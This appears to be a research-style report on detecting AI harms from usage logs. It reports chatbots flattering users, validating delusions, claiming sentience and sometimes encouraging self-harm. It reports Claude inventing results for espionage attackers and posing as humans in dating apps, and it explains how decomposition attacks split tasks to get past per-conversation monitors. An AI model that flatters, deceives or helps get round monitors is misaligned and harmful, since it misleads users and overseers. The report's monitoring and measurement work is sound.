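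The check also cannot measure how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases. A rate of 1 in 6,000 amounts to about 250 conversations out of 1.5 million. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated one in 1,000 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have produced 110 false cases, nearly half of 250. But the screening step probably made the rates too low, since in a separate check it discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figures as precise estimates.

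The more basic objection is that potential harm may never become actual harm. Sharma and colleagues respond by looking for "actualised" distortion, where the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. They found signs of distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100 and distorted action in about one in 5,600. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actualised distortion in value judgements.

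They regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. That is a fair point about missed cases, but false alarms are harder to rule out, because they had only a handful of real examples on which to check the classifiers for actualised distortion. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have raised many when they searched the larger data set for those examples. This offers some reassurance, but much less than a count of the classifiers' errors would.

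There is also no comparison group. A user who believed in a conspiracy after talking to Claude may have believed in it just as firmly before, and a friend might have written the same angry message. In one experiment that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. This supports a causal link between flattering advice and worse judgement, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's users would have acted differently without such advice. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, interviews with users and studies that follow people across conversations.

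Anthropic supplied the data and two of the four authors. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the same conversations. The company had little to gain from publishing unflattering results, but it chose the week, the product and the definitions. The authors published their rating instructions so that other companies could apply them to their own logs. As of December 2026, no other company appears to have published comparable rates, and no outside study seems to have directly confirmed or disputed Anthropic's.

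The closest follow-up, also from Anthropic, is *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that roughly 38,000 were requests for personal guidance. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality.

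Sycophantic guidance therefore appeared in about one in 190 of the conversations from different users. In the December study, about one conversation in 200 had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the graders were looking for different things. Both studies also found a high rate in conversations about relationships, which is less likely to be a coincidence. Like the first study, the later one cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and Anthropic acknowledges that this can't be determined from transcripts.

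Outside researchers have had one opportunity to study similar data. In a pilot run by Anthropic, a Stanford group analysed conversations from April and May 2026 and found that people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. This finding is consistent with a rate of one in 6,000, because that small a share of people could send every message exactly as written without changing what users usually do.

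### Approval now and regret later

Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations that users had rated and found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's judgement received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true for all three forms of distortion, so a company may not find the problem by reading user complaints.

Ratings fell well below average when a conversation had distorted users' value judgements or actions and there were signs that they had acted as a result. But users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they continued to think the belief was true.

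The drop is less surprising given that the classifiers counted expressions of regret as a sign that distortion had occurred, so they tended to pick out unhappy users. The result for value judgements is especially doubtful because the researchers never found a real example on which to check that classifier. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more balanced reply. It still matters that users did not mark these conversations down at the time, and that those who came to believe something false had no reason to do so later.

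Other research suggests that people may want this kind of reply even when they have an alternative. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports experiments in which most participants given a choice picked a sycophantic AI over a more balanced one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. Over several weeks, users of the sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their real social lives. Cheng and colleagues also found that people don't always endorse how they use AI. Their participants had underestimated how often they asked it for verdicts, and many were unhappy when they saw the figures.

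This matters because developers use approval to train their models. They often build a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of several replies people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people approve of a reply before they discover its consequences, the training will reward the reply even if they later regret it.

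Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would have this effect. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that distort a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used the preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies should have grown with the size of the set if the preference model favoured distortion, and shrunk if it discouraged it.

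The share of distorting replies hardly changed. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, was thus better than raw user approval but offered no real protection. The grader that identified distorting replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which would tend to hide any increase or decrease in the share.

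### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the problem had already occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable replies.

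Before the release, OpenAI ran its offline tests, which use prepared questions and no real users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the new version.

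OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users had meanwhile been publishing examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. An auditor with only model access could have found this failure before the release with the right prompt.

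The A/B test is more troubling for anyone who hopes that usage data will reveal harm, because OpenAI had evidence from real users before the release and that evidence favoured the update. The company measured whether people liked the replies, but it needed to know whether the replies were good for them. OpenAI admitted in a statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Using a grader to look for sycophancy in the same users' conversations might have led to a different result.

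OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and give more weight to the judgement of people who had tried the model. It also said it would treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the ratings looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

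OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. It did not say how many people had acted on the flattering advice.

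## Emotional dependency and decline over weeks of use

OpenAI judged its flattering GPT-4o update largely by how much people liked it over a short period. Dependency on a chatbot develops over weeks or months, and the user may be content for most of that time. An auditor can recognise it only by comparing a person's current use of the chatbot with their earlier use.

### Four signs of dependency

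Psychologists usually measure dependency with questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, scored people's emotional dependence on a chatbot from 1 to 5, based on how distressed they felt when separated from it and how much they felt they needed it. Logs contain no such scores, so an analyst with only logs must look for behaviour that suggests dependency. The table lists four signs, each of which requires a user-level record to detect.

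| Sign | What an analyst can measure for one account | What a single conversation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rising use | Time spent each week, and how much of it is late at night | Whether a three-hour session is the user's first or their ninetieth |
| Displaced human contact | How often the user mentions seeing friends and family or asking them for help | Whether the user mentioned them more a few months ago |
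| Distress when access ends | What the user does and writes after an outage, a usage limit or a change of model | How the user behaved before the interruption |
| Handing over decisions | How many choices the user asks the chatbot to make, and in how many areas of life | Whether the request is a one-off or a daily habit |

How much a chatbot replaces contact with other people is the hardest effect to measure, because users don't tell it about everyone they see. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can tell from those conversations whether she would have told one of them if she hadn't had the chatbot.

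Counting conversations also reveals little about which users are letting the AI make their decisions. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, according to an internal document described in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). That could mean that every user asks for advice in about one conversation in seven, or that one user in seven asks for nothing else.

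### Why a rate per conversation is not enough

Suppose that one conversation in 1,300 is harmful, which is the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs. If harm strikes conversations independently, a person who has 500 conversations a year has this chance of at least one harmful one:

1 − (1 − 1/1,300)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.32

On a service with a million such users, about 320,000 people would have a harmful conversation during the year, but only about 50 of them would have five or more.

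Now suppose all the harm falls on 1% of users. Each of those 10,000 people would have about 38 harmful conversations a year, and everyone else would have none. The total is still about 385,000 harmful conversations, and an auditor who sampled conversations at random would find that one in 1,300 was harmful either way.

User-level records would show whether the harm is concentrated in a few users or spread across many. The auditor could find users who had one harmful conversation and check their next one. It would be harmful one time in 1,300 if harmful conversations were independent of each other, and about one time in 13 if they were confined to 1% of users. The answer affects what the company should do, since it could try to identify and help 10,000 people in serious trouble, but would have to change the model to protect 320,000 people who each had one or two bad conversations.

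### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before late 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. That autumn it began research with the MIT Media Lab that combined logs, a survey and a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports all three.

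The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, which are instructions for a language model to look for a particular feature in a conversation. Five looked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. If one of these found its theme, narrower classifiers checked for details, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. They ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

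The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They classed anyone who was among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on any day as a "power user" and followed that person for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of the feature's users.

Power users triggered all the classifiers more often, in some cases more than twice as often. But even among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier rarely or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Emotional use was therefore heavily concentrated in a small share of users, although the classifiers detected emotional content rather than harm.

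Because the researchers had linked conversations by account, they could also measure how emotional use changed over time for each power user who had been active on at least 14 days. Emotional use was flat or falling for most of them, but rising for a small group that an average over all conversations would have hidden.

A short survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Only a minority of power users and of other respondents considered ChatGPT a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to, and reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. For about 400 people, the researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations, which suggests that the classifiers detected a real signal.

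Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it, using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. This produced nine groups of roughly 109 people.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, those using either of its two voices were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but these advantages faded with heavier use. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

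| Part of the research | What only this part could show | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Classified conversations | How emotional use varies between people in ordinary life, and how each person's use changes | No information about users' lives outside ChatGPT |
| Survey | How a large number of ordinary users regard ChatGPT | Only people who chose to answer, at one point in time |
| Randomised trial | Whether a voice or a type of topic changes people's well-being | Artificial tasks, a period of only four weeks, and the loss of 61% of recruits |

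### How many people are in trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that these percentages represent about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group.

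To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and searched real traffic for matches. It warned of false alarms but did not publish an error rate. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users (0.05%), false alarms would make up most of the 0.07% of users counted as showing possible psychosis or mania.

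OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. If every user sent 20 messages a week and the ones showing attachment were spread at random, they would come from about 0.6% of users, four times the share OpenAI found. Unless users average only about five messages a week, these messages must be concentrated among fewer users than a random spread would produce.

The weekly figures do not show how long anyone's problems last. The 1.2 million people with signs of heightened attachment could be the same people all year, which would suggest lasting dependency. They could also be different people every week, about 62 million over the year, which would look more like a brief reaction to a bad week. OpenAI could find out by linking its weekly results by account.

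OpenAI said that a recent update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in the areas it studied. Better replies may well help people, but this result does not show whether users became less attached or less distressed.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million and announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify if they might need support. It gave no new estimates of how many users were in distress. OpenAI had already warned that later estimates might not be comparable with its first ones because it expected to change its methods. By October, it had published its first report on teenagers' use, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

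### Logs from people who became deluded

To see how such a decline unfolds, researchers need the full conversations of people who came to harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations obtained from 19 people, or their families, who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that supports people in this situation.

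The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

After reading samples of the logs, the researchers listed 28 things to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A Gemini model then checked every message for them, using the three messages before it as context. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages. In 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot presented itself as sentient, and in 37.5% it told users that they or their ideas had great significance.

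All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to become romantic.

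Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. There were also 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives inconsistent figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts.

Two researchers checked every message that Gemini flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They rejected 12 of the 81 flags for suicide and 51 of the 133 for violence. Across all 28 features, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. These error rates are a reason to be cautious about any estimate that relies on automatic flags alone, including OpenAI's.

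The study cannot show how common delusional spirals are, because the researchers selected people who had experienced them. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the flattery in these logs caused the delusions. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, which would help supply a comparison.

### Seven months of warnings

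A lawsuit has made part of another user's record public, including scores from OpenAI's safety filters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported the same figure when the family first sued.

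According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. By March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often staying on past 2 a.m. The family says OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

If these figures are right, his flagged messages and his total use both grew about tenfold, so the share of his messages that were flagged hardly changed. A system that monitored only that share would have missed the decline, but one that counted weekly flags or hours of use would have detected it.

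Judging each message separately would not have worked well either. Only 23 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 90%, fewer than one a week on average. According to the complaint, the last image Adam sent, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0% for self-harm. The months of earlier messages were much stronger evidence of danger than that score.

OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement on cases like the Raines' lawsuit, because early court filings often leave out relevant circumstances. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in OpenAI's own tests on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when it was a longer conversation.

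Flags also achieve little if nobody acts on them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Lawsuits may make more records public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. A California court is also handling several private mental health cases together.

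### Whether heavy use causes loneliness

The Raines blame part of the growth in Adam's use on a change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's rules on self-harm in February 2025. His use did rise afterwards, but nobody can tell from one person's logs what would have happened without the change.

The same difficulty affects research on thousands of users. A chatbot may make people lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may also turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. Or something else, such as a job loss, may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. All three would leave similar patterns in the logs. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether rising emotional use came from the model's behaviour or from events in people's lives.

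Their trial contains some evidence for both directions. People who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialise less by the end (−0.22). The second relationship is stronger, but usage accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so some may have used it more because their social lives were already getting worse.

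A subtler problem is that the comparison between voice and text loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers assigned the versions at random, but then compared people who had spent the same amount of time, which the version itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.4. Someone who spent six minutes a day was therefore typical of the engaging voice group but unusually keen for the text group.

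The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less during the study, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A trial that randomly assigned how much people use a chatbot could show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more. Making vulnerable people use one for four hours a day would be unethical, but researchers could offer a random half of heavy users a daily limit and measure everyone's loneliness over several months. If those offered the limit used the chatbot less and became less lonely than the rest, heavy use was probably contributing to their loneliness. Including some people who give up chatbots altogether would show whether moderate use matters too.

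A company could also do this on a much larger scale by staggering product changes. It could give a new feature to a random half of its users in March and to the rest in June. Any difference between the halves from March to June would probably be due to the feature, but the company would have to ask users whether they were lonelier. Phang and colleagues think people should give informed consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so a company could not ethically run this one as a routine product test.

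Researchers could fill in the missing information about users' lives by asking the same people about loneliness every month and matching their answers to their account logs. If use usually rose before loneliness did, that would count against the idea that loneliness leads people to use chatbots. It would not rule out another cause, such as a divorce, which might affect use first and loneliness later. Linked surveys are therefore most useful when combined with a randomised limit on use or a change that reaches users at different times.

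Any of these studies would need either a very large sample or a carefully chosen one. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in a given week, a trial of 981 typical users would include one or two such people. Getting 100 of them into each of two groups would take about 133,000 participants. Recruiting from the heaviest users would require far fewer, but to find those users, outside researchers would need the provider's logs or people willing to donate their own.

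## Misuse spread over many accounts, users and months

An analyst who suspects dependency can follow one account over time. But analysts usually have to compare the records of many accounts to detect aggregate misuse, where many small uses add up to harm, or slow misuse campaigns, where someone splits up a harmful project.

Banning the right accounts can stop a campaign but does little against aggregate misuse, because each user adds so little to the total. The provider usually has to change the product instead. An analyst can measure aggregate misuse by counting what all users did in a given week, without having to link accounts to one another as they would to expose a campaign.

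### Millions of images from one chatbot

The best-measured case of aggregate misuse involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on X, the social network xAI owns, where users can ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly.

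Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They got the totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find images of women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

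The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, separately estimated the number of sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

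Because the sample is large, chance error could move the 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction, and it could put the figure for children between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Differences in definitions matter far more. CCDH counted men, women and children and treated swimwear as revealing, while the Times counted only women. In a third analysis, of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) put the share showing people in minimal clothing at 53%. Classifying pictures with software also doesn't establish whether the people shown agreed to them.

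The case only partly fits the idea of aggregate misuse. A single fake nude can seriously harm the person in it, even if a request to put someone in a bikini may look like a joke. The users were also not entirely independent of one another. CIR's *Grok’d*, a quick study by an investigations group, covers 1,625 abusive requests that users made in one hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording, and a few prolific accounts made a substantial share of them. CIR thought some of the requests about men looked like coordinated harassment. However, it had searched by keyword, which tends to turn up repeated wording.

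X reduced the abuse by changing the product. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the following week it said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. By 13 or 14 January the share on X had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*.

### Why outsiders could count

Outsiders could make these estimates because anyone on X could read Grok's replies. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) did so over a longer period in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They set up ten accounts that opened Grok's replies page at random times of day and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty per visit. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image made by Grok.

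An AI model flagged 2,643 of these conversations. After checks by human annotators, the researchers estimated that about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations they could analyse, had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent. Private individuals made up 23% of the targets. The 3% rate is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because the researchers' definition was narrower and X had already imposed its restrictions.

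Even in these public records, the researchers could not retrieve the image from 1,436 conversations, probably because the user or X had deleted it. If every missing image had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.7%.

Conger and colleagues reported in January that users could still generate sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website, and AI Forensics found that these could be far more explicit than the ones on X. A CIR staff member uploaded a childhood photo of themselves and got back a version in a bikini. As with any chatbot that people use in private, outsiders could not count how many people had asked for such images, because only xAI had the records.

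Public access can also end. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the research of AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, while the group was studying sexualised images on the platform. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's images in early 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the case as a test of that law in December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

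### An espionage campaign in routine pieces

Most public evidence about slow campaigns comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have found on their own services. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

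The attackers' software split each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The attackers also put in far more data than Claude wrote back, a sign that Claude was sorting through stolen material instead of explaining things to a reader. An analyst could see these patterns in the telemetry without reading any conversations.

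The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them. The company gave no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the operation had gone unnoticed. The operation ran at machine speed, and it is grouped with slow campaigns only because the attackers split the work into jobs that did not individually reveal the whole operation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but it inferred this from the pace and volume of activity and did not publish the records behind the estimate. It also did not list any network addresses or malicious files that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Anthropic found that Claude had often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work. What an agent writes in a log is therefore weak evidence of what the attackers stole.

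### Thousands of accounts with the same habits

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy honest customer could easily match.

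| Company accused | Exchanges | Signals that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

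A typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of people might make for their work. The request became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts belonged to services that resell access to Claude. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

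Anthropic did not say how long the three campaigns had lasted. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Readers have good reason to treat this report with some caution. Distillation is a normal technique, the accused companies are Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic used the case to argue for the export controls it already supported. Anthropic says industry partners sometimes saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it does not name the partners.

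The practice continued despite bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

The same report describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised them as fully human, but Claude played about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking once they ran out of free messages. The system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single exchange showed the deception or the charges, so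 a reviewer reading a conversation might have thought the user knew they were talking to an AI.

Anthropic warns that its September report covers its most notable cases, not typical misuse. The report can also only include campaigns that left enough evidence for the company to find them.

### Harm from combining safe answers

Researchers had described this weakness before the companies published these cases. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that a weaker model can pass harmless-looking subtasks to a stronger, well-behaved one, according to the summary in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The stronger model never has to answer a question it should refuse, so testing each model alone would miss the danger.

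*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested whether a provider could catch such misuse by remembering earlier requests. It found that splitting up a task worked better than the leading methods of tricking a model into answering a forbidden question directly. The researchers built a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations. It helped, but split-up tasks could still often get past it.

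*Magnet* (2026) compared sending the pieces of a task in one conversation with sending the same pieces to separate agents. Outright refusals became less common among the failed attempts as the pieces were spread out. Some models were no easier to misuse this way, but because others were, *Magnet* argues that providers should monitor everything a user does across sessions instead of judging one conversation at a time.

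In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which a weaker model planned the work and gave narrow jobs to agents running GPT-5.2 in separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by directing the stronger agents. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as earlier attacks.

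### From one request to a case for review

Most filters score each request for suspicion and use the score only to allow or block the request. A system that looks for such campaigns also keeps scores that are too low to justify blocking, because several weak suspicions may add up to a strong one.

Next, the system links accounts. The February extraction case involved shared payment methods, coordinated timing and related network addresses. The system can also link requests by content. Brown and colleagues convert each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and place it in the nearest existing cluster of earlier conversations. This way, the system only has to compare a new request with a limited number of clusters. Comparing it with every past conversation would be too slow for live traffic.

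Linking requests by account can mislead, because an account doesn't always correspond to one person. In one case in Anthropic's September report, a single account relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. In another, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests would have appeared under the victim's name.

The third step is to accumulate evidence over time. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, and certain signals are each ten times as common among campaign accounts as among others. If an account shows one of these signals, the odds that it belongs to a campaign rise to about 1 in 10,000. If it shows five, and the signals are independent, the odds are about even. Brown and colleagues use a simpler rule that adds up the highest suspicion scores in a cluster and flags the cluster for a closer look when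 the sum passes a threshold.

The last step is to decide whether the group of accounts is really a campaign. Brown and colleagues' system has a language model read the conversations together. Companies also use human investigators, who can ask for more records, ban the accounts or, in the most serious cases, consider telling the police. Anthropic used automatic safeguards and investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

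In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. Six people with full knowledge of how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. The system also caught ordinary attempts to trick the model, because people reused the same tricks across accounts.

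### A thousand bad accounts among 100 million

Real traffic contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which makes even an excellent detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to campaigns. A detector catches 99% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 true hits

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

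Fewer than 1% of the roughly 101,000 flagged accounts involve misuse. If the provider banned them all, it would lock out about 100 innocent customers for every guilty one. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each account, they would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year.

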